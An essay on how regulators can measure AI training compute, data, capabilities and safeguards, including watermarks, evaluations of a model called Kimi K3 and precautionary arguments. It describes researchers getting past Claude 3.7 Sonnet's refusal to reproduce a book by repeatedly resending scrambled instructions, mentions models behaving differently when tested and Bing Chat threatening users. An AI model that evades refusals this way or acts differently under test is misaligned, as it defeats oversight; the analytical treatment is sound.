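### What 6ND leaves out

Developers now do a good deal of training by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) puts the compute for writing the answers at 2ND and for training on them at 6ND. The method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also runs each answer through a fixed reference model, which adds another 2ND if that model is the same size. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes and trains on a trillion tokens this way, it takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while plain 6ND gives 2.4 × 10²⁴. The gap is larger on hard problems, because a model that needs 20 attempts to find one correct solution uses 40ND to write them and only 6ND to train on the correct one.

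Synthetic data, text that a model wrote for use in training, raises a similar problem. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. It needn't count the computation behind synthetic data that anyone can download, since that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Erben and colleagues' own accounting rule would leave out all synthetic data, although they note that the AI Act's preamble mentions it.

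The exemption for public material gives a developer a reason to publish its own half-finished components before using them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began.

Distillation is the larger loophole. The developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the developer uses another 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a 70-billion-parameter student on them. The student's recorded compute is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the EU threshold. This total excludes the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher.

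Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. Its developer produced it partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and the budget left out the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues understood the Commission's draft guidelines to count the training of the model being distilled, but the final guidelines exclude it. One argument for the exclusion is that a weak model distilled from a strong one would otherwise count as very large, but the exclusion can also make a strong distilled model look very small.

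Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model after training. Each token that the 70-billion-parameter model writes takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering takes 200 times as much computation as writing 500, and may let the model solve much harder problems, but its training compute stays the same. Erben and colleagues list this among the reasons the link between training compute and capability has weakened.

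### Finding out what a model learned from

The easiest evidence to get about training data is the developer's own account. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a good idea of what a useful account contains. It asks for the five largest sources of each kind of data, including public datasets, licensed material, users' conversations and text written by other models. It also asks how the developer filtered the data and whether any third party has direct access to it.

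The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. For models released before August 2025, its guidelines let developers leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, if they disclose and justify the gaps. A summary has no margin of error, as a FLOP count does. A description such as "publicly available web pages" may be accurate, but a novelist can't tell from it whether her book was included.

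A tester can use a membership test to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. A model should assign slightly higher probabilities to the words of passages it was trained on than to those of similar passages it never processed, so the tester compares the two. A fair comparison is hard to find. A model may predict a famous chapter well because hundreds of websites quote it, and a single obscure document among trillions of tokens leaves very little trace. The test therefore indicates only how likely it is that the text was included. It also requires the model's word probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

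Extraction gives stronger evidence. The standard test prompts a model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known text and checks whether it produces the next 50 word for word. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches.

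The researchers recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without any tricks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, so they sent it versions of the instruction with odd capitals and swapped characters. The 258th attempt worked, and they recovered 95.8%. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and refused to continue after the first chapter, so they recovered 4.0%.

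These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1's score probably reflects its refusals more than its memory. Harry Potter was also an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

A regulator can therefore treat a successful extraction as good evidence that the text was in the training data, but can't infer from a failed one that it was absent. A developer could improve its test result by blocking long quotations in the output without removing the book from the weights. Testers with access to the weights avoid that problem. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times more heavily than the researchers had estimated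 as a worst case.

### Files, fingerprints and levels of access

Architecture is the property an inspector can measure most precisely. The configuration file gives the number of layers and their width, and a plain transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion parameters, close to OpenAI's figure of 175 billion. An official could also confirm the parameter count from the size of the weights file, without copying any of it. For example, 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes.

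The developer might still show the official one model and serve customers another. A cryptographic hash helps detect this. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different string. A regulator could record the hash of the model it tested and later ask an auditor to compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. This resembles the German rule that gives each trading algorithm an identifying number, except that a company can't reuse a hash after changing the file.

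Any change to a model's weights changes their hash, so a hash can't distinguish minor changes from serious ones. Companies often round a model's weights to save memory, which may hardly affect its answers but gives it a new hash. Fine-tuning that removes every safeguard also gives it a new hash. Customers can't calculate the hash through an interface, so checking it requires access to the servers.

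What an outsider can establish depends on the level of access:

| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text interface | Answers, refusals and some memorised passages | The model's size, and whether the company has quietly replaced it |
| Interface with word probabilities | Membership of a text in the training data, with some uncertainty | The weights and the data |
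| Fine-tuning through the interface | Whether a little more training restores behaviour that the developer had suppressed | The weights and the original data |
| Weights on the developer's premises | Size, hash and internal calculations | The data and the training records |
| Downloaded weights | The same, for as long as the tester likes and without the developer watching | The data and the training records |
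| Weights, data, code and logs | The compute total, the presence of any text, and in principle a stretch of the training itself | Whatever the developer left out of the records |

Much of a model's history remains unknown even when its weights can be downloaded. Someone who downloads Llama can count its parameters exactly but has to rely on Meta's figure for the number of training tokens.

### Measuring changes made downstream

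The EU guidelines use compute to judge whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has changed it enough to take on duties of its own. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the company may become responsible for the new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, with fallback thresholds for companies that can't find out the original figure.

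For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to fine-tuning on five trillion tokens. A specialist company that fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens uses 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50,000 times less. The criterion exempts nearly every small business, but it is a poor measure of how the change affected the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that downstream developers can increase risk by improving a model's abilities or weakening its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. A developer may need very little compute to remove a model's refusal to discuss chemical weapons.

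A regulator could instead compare how the two versions behave. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing the models' overall capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, as well as proxies such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. The individual answers matter because two versions can both score 80% on a test while failing different questions. Compute is much easier to check, so a regulator might use it to sort the cases and keep behavioural comparisons for models with safeguards worth protecting. The regulator would still need a way to spot the small modifications that matter.

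### What developers disclose

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall is due to changes in the index, because Wan and colleagues made some questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%.

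Companies disclosed least about how they built their models. On the 34 questions about data, compute and other inputs, the average score was 9.2. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored no more than three. A large majority answered only one of these questions, with nine of the 13 companies naming their compute provider. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Without a model's size, N, an outsider can't do the 6ND calculation.

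Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish theirs but scored only 32 and 26. IBM earned every point for inputs and 95 overall, so full disclosure is at least possible for a company that sells mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. The index measures only whether a company discloses something, so a false figure could earn the same point as a true one.

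In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, so readers can no longer use one to help check the other. The 2024 figures imply about 0.8 to 1.05 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, would manage about 1.03 × 10¹⁸, so the two figures are at least plausible together. Energy is a rough guide to compute because chips and cooling systems vary, but the electricity company also has a record of how much was used.

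### Checking the claims without taking the secrets

Regulators can do much of this checking without holding a company's data or weights. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute by both methods so that officials can compare the results. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That margin is wide enough for a developer to report 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations as 9 × 10²⁴, a fourfold understatement, and fall below the EU threshold without being flagged. A developer intent on cheating would also make the two estimates match, and Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison can't detect outright fraud.

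Evidence from a third party is more useful than the developer's own. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, for billing. These records set an upper limit on the compute used in a training run without revealing anything about the model's design. But a developer can split the work between several cloud companies or use its own data centre. About 75% of data centres are also outside Europe, where an EU regulator may struggle to demand records.

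Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports like financial accounts, with a calculation for each activity and a justification for anything the developer leaves out. An auditor bound to secrecy could examine the entries and give the regulator only the total. The same auditor could search the training data on the developer's premises and report whether a given book is there. The Commission can also demand information directly, and the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets.

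Chips might eventually record the compute and data used in training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a system that counts operations in hardware and records a hash of all data entering the cluster. The hashes are meant to stop a developer from doing part of the training elsewhere and bringing in the results as ordinary data. A log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes.

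None of this proves that a particular model came from a particular dataset. A developer could train on pirated books and then show the auditor a clean collection of licensed ones. A hash of the data, filed before training began, would show that nobody had altered the collection since, but not that the developer had used it. An auditor could test that by taking two saved versions of the model from different points in training, repeating the steps between them with the declared data, and checking whether the result matches the second version. This takes a lot of computation for a large model, and small numerical differences between chips complicate the comparison. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists such "proof of learning" among the field's unsolved problems, along with the verification of training data and computing workloads.

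Undeclared training runs are even harder to detect, because there is no report to check. Erben and colleagues suggest identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big computing clusters and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. That could catch a developer who has hidden most of a training run, but an honest company that found a more efficient method, or distilled a stronger model as the rules allow, would look the same.

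## Measuring what a model does and whether it can be changed

An inspector can also test how a model behaves, regardless of how the developer built it. A rule might limit the model's skill at a dangerous task, how often it complies with harmful requests, or how many false statements it makes. The rule might also forbid the model to treat two groups of people unequally, or require a mark that identifies its output as machine-made. A behavioural score depends on the tester's tasks, tools and effort as well as on the model, so a rule that uses such a score has to specify all three.

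### Building a capability evaluation

Testers first turn a feared skill into tasks whose outcomes they can check. "Helps with cyberattacks" is too vague to score, but testers can check whether a computer ran the intruder's code. That makes hacking one of the easier dangerous skills to test. For biology, testers mostly have to rely on written answers or expensive laboratory trials.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. Testers often combine long exercises like this with short ones, because a model may complete every short task and still fail to complete a long attack. The security company Irregular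 used bounded technical tasks, attack scenarios with several stages, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A language model only produces text, so the tester needs a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The tester also chooses the instructions, the tools and how long the model may reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* specifies maximum reasoning effort, and for one coding test it gives a separate score for the harness the official leaderboard uses. A developer hoping to stay below a regulatory limit could get a low score from a capable model by giving it poor tools. A model that recognises that it is being tested may also behave differently.

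Refusals can also hide a skill. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the two institutes tested American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. The scores therefore describe what those models can do, which may be more than a customer can get from them. A rule should state whether it limits what a model can do or what customers can get from it. For a model with public weights, the score without safeguards matters more, since users can remove them.

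The tester then decides how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task half the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three tries is

1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 87.5%

An attacker who can easily try again cares more about this figure than about the 50%. But allowing many attempts hides differences between models. A model that succeeds on 70% of tries reaches 97.3% after three tries, and after ten tries both models are above 99.9%.

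A score also depends on what counts as success. According to TechInformed, K3 scored 32% on exploit development, against 24% for the rival model GLM-5.2. But K3 did not run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Forkast reports that in the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for American frontier models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. K3 would therefore be covered by a law restricting models that can complete half the steps on average, but not by one restricting models that can finish most of their attacks.

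One success in ten attempts is compatible with very different underlying rates. The standard exact method, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply to language models in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 44.5%. If the limit were a 20% success rate, a regulator could neither clear K3 nor show that it had exceeded the limit. When a model never succeeds in n attempts, the upper end of the interval is

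1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For zero successes in 41 tasks, this gives 8.6%. The calculation assumes the tasks are a random sample of all similar tasks, but testers choose their tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Harmful requests and red teams

To measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, a tester sends it a list of them and has people or another program label each answer. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal one time and instructions the next. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at one randomness setting and four at a higher one. Even a model that gives no harmful answers in 1,000 trials could still have a true rate of up to 0.37%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 3,700 harmful answers per million such requests.

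Attackers also go beyond the tester's list. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and adapt to the model's responses. Ahmed and colleagues did something similar when they got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce a book with the 258th version of their instruction. If a model has a 99% chance of refusing each version, independently of the others, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 258 versions will succeed. A tester who sent the original wording a few times would probably have recorded only refusals.

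A red team's successful attack is good evidence because others can replay it, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because it also reflects the team's skill, time and access. A regulator also cannot turn the team's results into a compliance rate, because the team picks the requests most likely to work. A rule about effort is easier to write. For example, it could require a certain number of hours from outside testers and a retest after the developer fixes the problems they find.

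### False statements and bias

The rate of false statements depends heavily on the questions. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) cites research that found error rates of 17–33% in legal AI products, including some that their makers had advertised as "hallucination-free", and 58–88% when general-purpose models answered legal questions. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3% in Moonshot's stress test for K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes Moonshot's warning that it chose difficult prompts and that these are not everyday error rates.

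The error rate also depends on the unit counted. An answer with twenty claims, one of them false, has an error rate of 5% if the tester counts claims and 100% if the tester counts answers. A developer could lower the rate by training the model to say "I don't know" more often. A rule on false statements would therefore need to specify the questions, the unit and a minimum share of questions the model must answer.

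A tester can look for bias by sending the same job application under two different names and comparing the results. Deciding what should be equal is harder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites COMPAS, a statistical program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

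Equal false alarm rates are one reasonable standard, but they can conflict with others. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 200 out of 1,000 in another. A program flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and two thirds of the people it flags in each group reoffend. The program treats the groups alike by both measures, but it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 40%, and 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10%. No imperfect program can equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. The same problem arises when a language model screens job applicants, so legislators have to choose which inequality to forbid before anyone can measure compliance.

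### Recognising a model's output

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) presents a widely used scheme for text. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the preceding text to select a pseudorandom set of favoured tokens from the vocabulary. It raises their scores slightly, so the model chooses them more often. Readers are unlikely to notice, because several words would usually fit. A detector reconstructs the sets and counts how many of the text's tokens came from them.

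In unmarked text, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains, this count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If chance would pick a favoured token with probability p, a text of T tokens should contain about pT of them. The detector compares this with the actual count, g:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

For a text of 200 tokens with p = 0.5 and 140 favoured tokens,

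z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7

Chance alone would produce a count this high in roughly one passage in 130 million. Under the rule in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), a detector with a threshold of z = 4 would flag any 200-token text with at least 129 favoured tokens.

The false-alarm figure is probably too low. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the z-test wrongly flags text more often than the theory predicts. One likely reason is that people repeat phrases. The same preceding words produce the same favoured list, so the tokens aren't independent the way coin tosses are. A university that checks thousands of essays would want a higher threshold.

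Paraphrasing weakens the signal because each new word can also change the favoured list for the words after it. Suppose a rewrite leaves only 40% of the 200 tokens with their original lists. About 70% of those are still favoured, but the share among the rest falls back to 50%. The expected count is then

200 × (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 116

which gives a z of about 2.3, too low to flag. A longer text would compensate, since z grows with the square root of T, and the same rewrite would reach the threshold of 4 at 625 tokens. This fits the expectation in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) that paraphrasing increases the amount of text needed for confident detection. For paraphrased passages of only 100 tokens, *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) found that the watermark did essentially no better than chance.

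Developers can make the pattern harder to remove. In one test in *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), paraphrasing cut the detection rate for the favoured-list watermark to 49%, while a combination of three watermarks kept it above 95%. Developers can also favour the listed tokens more strongly, though this somewhat lowers the quality of the text.

A regulator can run the detector without access to the model if it has the size of the favoured list and the function that generates the list. But a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another developer may not use one, and someone who runs a downloaded model can skip the watermarking step.

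### Statements of intended behaviour

A model specification is a document that uses principles and examples to set out how a developer's model should behave. In *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that governments could require companies to publish one. When he wrote, only OpenAI had done so. Lambert thinks that rules based on model size are losing support, and that harm is more closely connected to the work developers do after pre-training to prepare a model for its users.

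Lambert's main argument is that a specification helps outsiders tell a bug from a decision. Suppose a model helps someone break into a network. If the specification requires the model to refuse, its training has failed and the developer should fix it. If the specification permits the behaviour, the developer chose it, and Lambert thinks the developer could reasonably bear more of the liability. The British and American testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Forkast describes help with developing exploits as part of the system's design, which would make the behaviour a decision in Lambert's terms. Regulators could then question Moonshot about its policy instead of arguing over whether its training had worked.

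Lambert would start with disclosure and audits and leave financial penalties for later. A specification reveals little about a company's data or methods, so companies have less reason to resist publishing it, and people who aren't researchers can read it. But an auditor still has to test whether the model follows the specification. If companies were more liable for behavior they intended than for bugs, they would have a reason to promise strict refusals and call every failure a bug. A regulator could discourage this by setting a deadline for fixing bugs or a limit on how often they occur.

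### Removing a skill from the training data

A regulator who finds that a model is too good at something dangerous needs a change it can require the developer to make. Moonshot tried one such change, data filtering, on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. According to Maier, the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this further training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

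Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. A task counted as solved if the model ran its own code within three attempts. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that advanced the frontier of hacking ability.

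The original K3 had scored 33.3% on this test, according to Constantin. Further training added 57.2 points without the filtering and 47.7 with it, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The three-attempt rule may hide part of the effect. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the single-attempt success rates would be about 54% without filtering and 43% with it. Even so, the released model was still good at hacking, probably because much of the knowledge needed for an exploit is ordinary programming knowledge.

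AISI reached a similar conclusion in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). The filtered model did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Filtering might work better for skills that depend on specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, because a model is less likely to pick up those facts from general material.

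### Changing a finished model

Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests is much cheaper than retraining it, but the refusals are fragile. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that small changes to the weights undo alignment produced by further training. They cite research in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety even when the user didn't intend it to.

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. In a common version, the developer trains the model to do worse on a "forget" set, such as texts about a pathogen, while training it on a "retain" set to preserve its other abilities. A tester should measure performance on both sets and ask about the forgotten subject in different words and languages. A tougher check is to fine-tune the model on a little related text. If a few hundred examples restore the old score, the developer has probably hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

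An output filter is a separate program that does not change the model. It reads the model's answers, and often the users' requests, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A tester has to count both the dangerous requests the filter misses and the harmless ones it blocks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter correctly classifies 99% of dangerous requests and 99% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Users would complain about the blocked harmless requests, so the developer would be under pressure to loosen the filter.

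Publishing the weights affects these methods differently:

| Change | How to check that it worked | How someone with the weights could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Compare the model with a version trained on everything | Find the missing material and train the model on it |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | Send harmful requests, including disguised ones | Fine-tune the model a little more |
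| Unlearning | Test forgotten and retained skills, then try to restore the forgotten ones | Fine-tune on related text, with varying success |
| Output filter | Count missed dangerous requests and blocked harmless ones | Run the model without the filter |

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can update the safeguards, and a government can order it to withdraw the model. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the shutdown of two flagship models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after evidence of a possible way around their safeguards. Nobody could enforce such an order for K3.1 Pro, because users have already downloaded the weights. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and its December results suggest the gap has broadly held. Once a skill is found in the best closed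 models, regulators therefore have roughly that long to prepare before it becomes available without safeguards.

### Formal certificates

An ordinary test covers only the answers the tester saw. A formal certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a model's behaviour under stated conditions, and some certificates cover every answer the model could give to a prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) presents a program that produces such certificates for short answers.

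A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree, and their probabilities add up to one. BEAVER explores the most likely branches first, and a separate checker labels each finished answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.88 and the unacceptable ones 0.05. The remaining 0.07 is unexplored, so the chance of an acceptable answer must lie between 0.88 and 0.95. Further exploration narrows the range. Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of harm, but it can never show that a prompt is safe.

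Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable answer was more than 10%. For toxic language, BEAVER certified 281 prompts as risky for Google's Gemma-3-12B and 54 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. For insecure code, the totals were much closer, at 117 and 103, so a good result on one behaviour does not reliably predict a good result on another. On the toxicity task, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling with the same budget.

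The researchers also examined two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code they drafted in their reasoning was acceptable, the final answer was still certifiably risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% of the time for the other. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have missed these failures.

BEAVER gives the same result each time for the same model, prompts and settings, which would suit a regulator. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish certified rates that buyers can recalculate. But the answers in their tests were at most 32 tokens long, about a sentence or two, whereas the simulated network attack allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens. The number of branches grows too quickly for the method to cover outputs anywhere near that long. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, and its guarantee depends on how well the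 checker defines an unacceptable answer.

Amo Alonso and Pavone want regulators to consider certificates because developers can overfit or game a benchmark. In one of their examples, a small Gemma model could reach barely half the possible range of formality in its writing, even after five rounds of correction. Their method relies on sampled conversations, so they go too far in arguing that such a certificate holds whatever prompts people use. With formality divided into ten levels, 528 conversations are enough by their formula to find, with 95% confidence, every level that at least 1% of such conversations would reach, but an attacker may need only one conversation in a million.

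### Approving changes in advance

Developers update their models often, and a certificate for one set of weights does not cover the next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software that changes after it goes on sale. Rost describes the FDA's solution, the Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which the manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

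A plan for the hospital that uses Northmoor's Kestrel to rank emergency patients might allow monthly fine-tuning on new medical records. Northmoor would have to repeat an agreed set of tests each time, and withdraw the update if errors rose above a fixed limit or if the rankings became less accurate for one group of patients. A new tool or use would fall outside the plan and require a fresh review. This would avoid a weakness in Germany's rule on trading algorithms, which lets firms decide which changes are "material".

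The FDA has mostly dealt with products simpler than general-purpose models. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, three quarters of them in radiology, and none used generative AI. A program that looks for tumours has one main task, so its maker can list most of the ways an update might make it worse. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model on medical records might also weaken its refusals or cause it to repeat patients' details, so the agreed tests would have to cover much more than how well it ranks patients.

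## The case for governing by risk scenarios

People who would base regulation on risk scenarios mostly have in mind harms that withdrawing a model would not undo, such as an engineered epidemic, a long failure of a national power grid, or an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down. If a triage model makes more errors after an update, the hospital can withdraw the update, but a regulator who waits to observe one of these larger harms will act too late. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the regulator has to act before the release.

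People can sometimes foresee a disaster that has no recent precedent. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) gives the example of Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt after more than a century of quiet. The comparison slightly overstates how well people can forecast AI disasters, since geologists had studied other eruptions and could measure the earthquakes and the growing bulge in the mountainside.

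A clean record can also be weak evidence of safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. By the formula used earlier for hacking tests with no successes, those nine launches were compatible with a true failure rate of up to 34%. AI models have a much longer record, but it comes almost entirely from ordinary users, so it provides little evidence about the rare person who has both a laboratory and a wish to kill.

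### The precautionary argument

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends a precautionary approach to AI. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument is:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, or help someone else cause one.
2. The chance of this is more than trivial, although nobody can state it precisely.
3. Once anyone observes the catastrophe, it is too late to prevent it.
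4. Some rules that lawmakers could adopt now would make it less likely or less severe.
5. Those rules would cost far less than the catastrophe, and lawmakers could repeal them if the danger turned out to be imaginary.
6. When nobody can state the probabilities and one policy risks a catastrophe, lawmakers should choose the policy with the best worst case.
7. Therefore lawmakers should adopt the rules now.

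Decision theorists call the principle in step 6 maximin, because it maximises the minimum. The usual alternative is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the policy with the best expected value. The table below gives invented losses in billions of dollars. Regulation costs $10 billion whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, regulation cuts the damage from $1,000 billion to $100 billion.

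| | Danger is real | Danger is imaginary |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 110 | 10 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 |

The worst case is a loss of 110 under regulation and 1,000 under waiting, so maximin favours regulation. The expected losses depend on p, the probability that the danger is real:

regulate: 10 + 100p

wait: 1,000p

Regulation has a lower expected loss than waiting when p, the probability of the risk scenario, is above 10/900, or about 1.1%. If p is 5%, the expected loss is 15 with regulation and 50 with waiting, and both expected value and maximin favour regulation. If p is 0.1%, the expected losses are 10.1 and 1, so expected value favours waiting, while maximin still favours regulation.

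Someone who fears human extinction rarely needs maximin to justify regulation. If the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, with damage of 100,000 unregulated and 10,000 regulated, expected value would favour regulation whenever p exceeded about one in 9,000. The choice between maximin and expected value matters more for harms that are very large but limited, like a bad epidemic.

Taken literally, maximin supports the same policy even when the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion, which would justify banning almost anything. Tokson avoids this by limiting it to risks that are more than trivial. But to decide whether a risk is trivial, lawmakers need at least a rough idea of its probability. Tokson takes his estimates from surveys of AI experts, and other scholars consider such estimates meaningless. With the numbers in the table, a lawmaker who counted anything below 1% as trivial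 would reach nearly the same conclusions using either method. The argument therefore depends less on maximin than it seems to, and more on the claims about probability and cost.

### When a demand for evidence delays the evidence

Before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risks, several of the state's members of Congress told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In his veto he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they object to demanding a lot of it before adopting any rule, because some rules produce that evidence.

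They argue that the existing evidence is also biased. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Researchers can't cite what companies don't publish, a complaint Rieder and Hofmann also made about online platforms. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily find and suppress openly racist statements, but subtler associations persist. Many researchers also have financial ties to the companies that regulation would affect.

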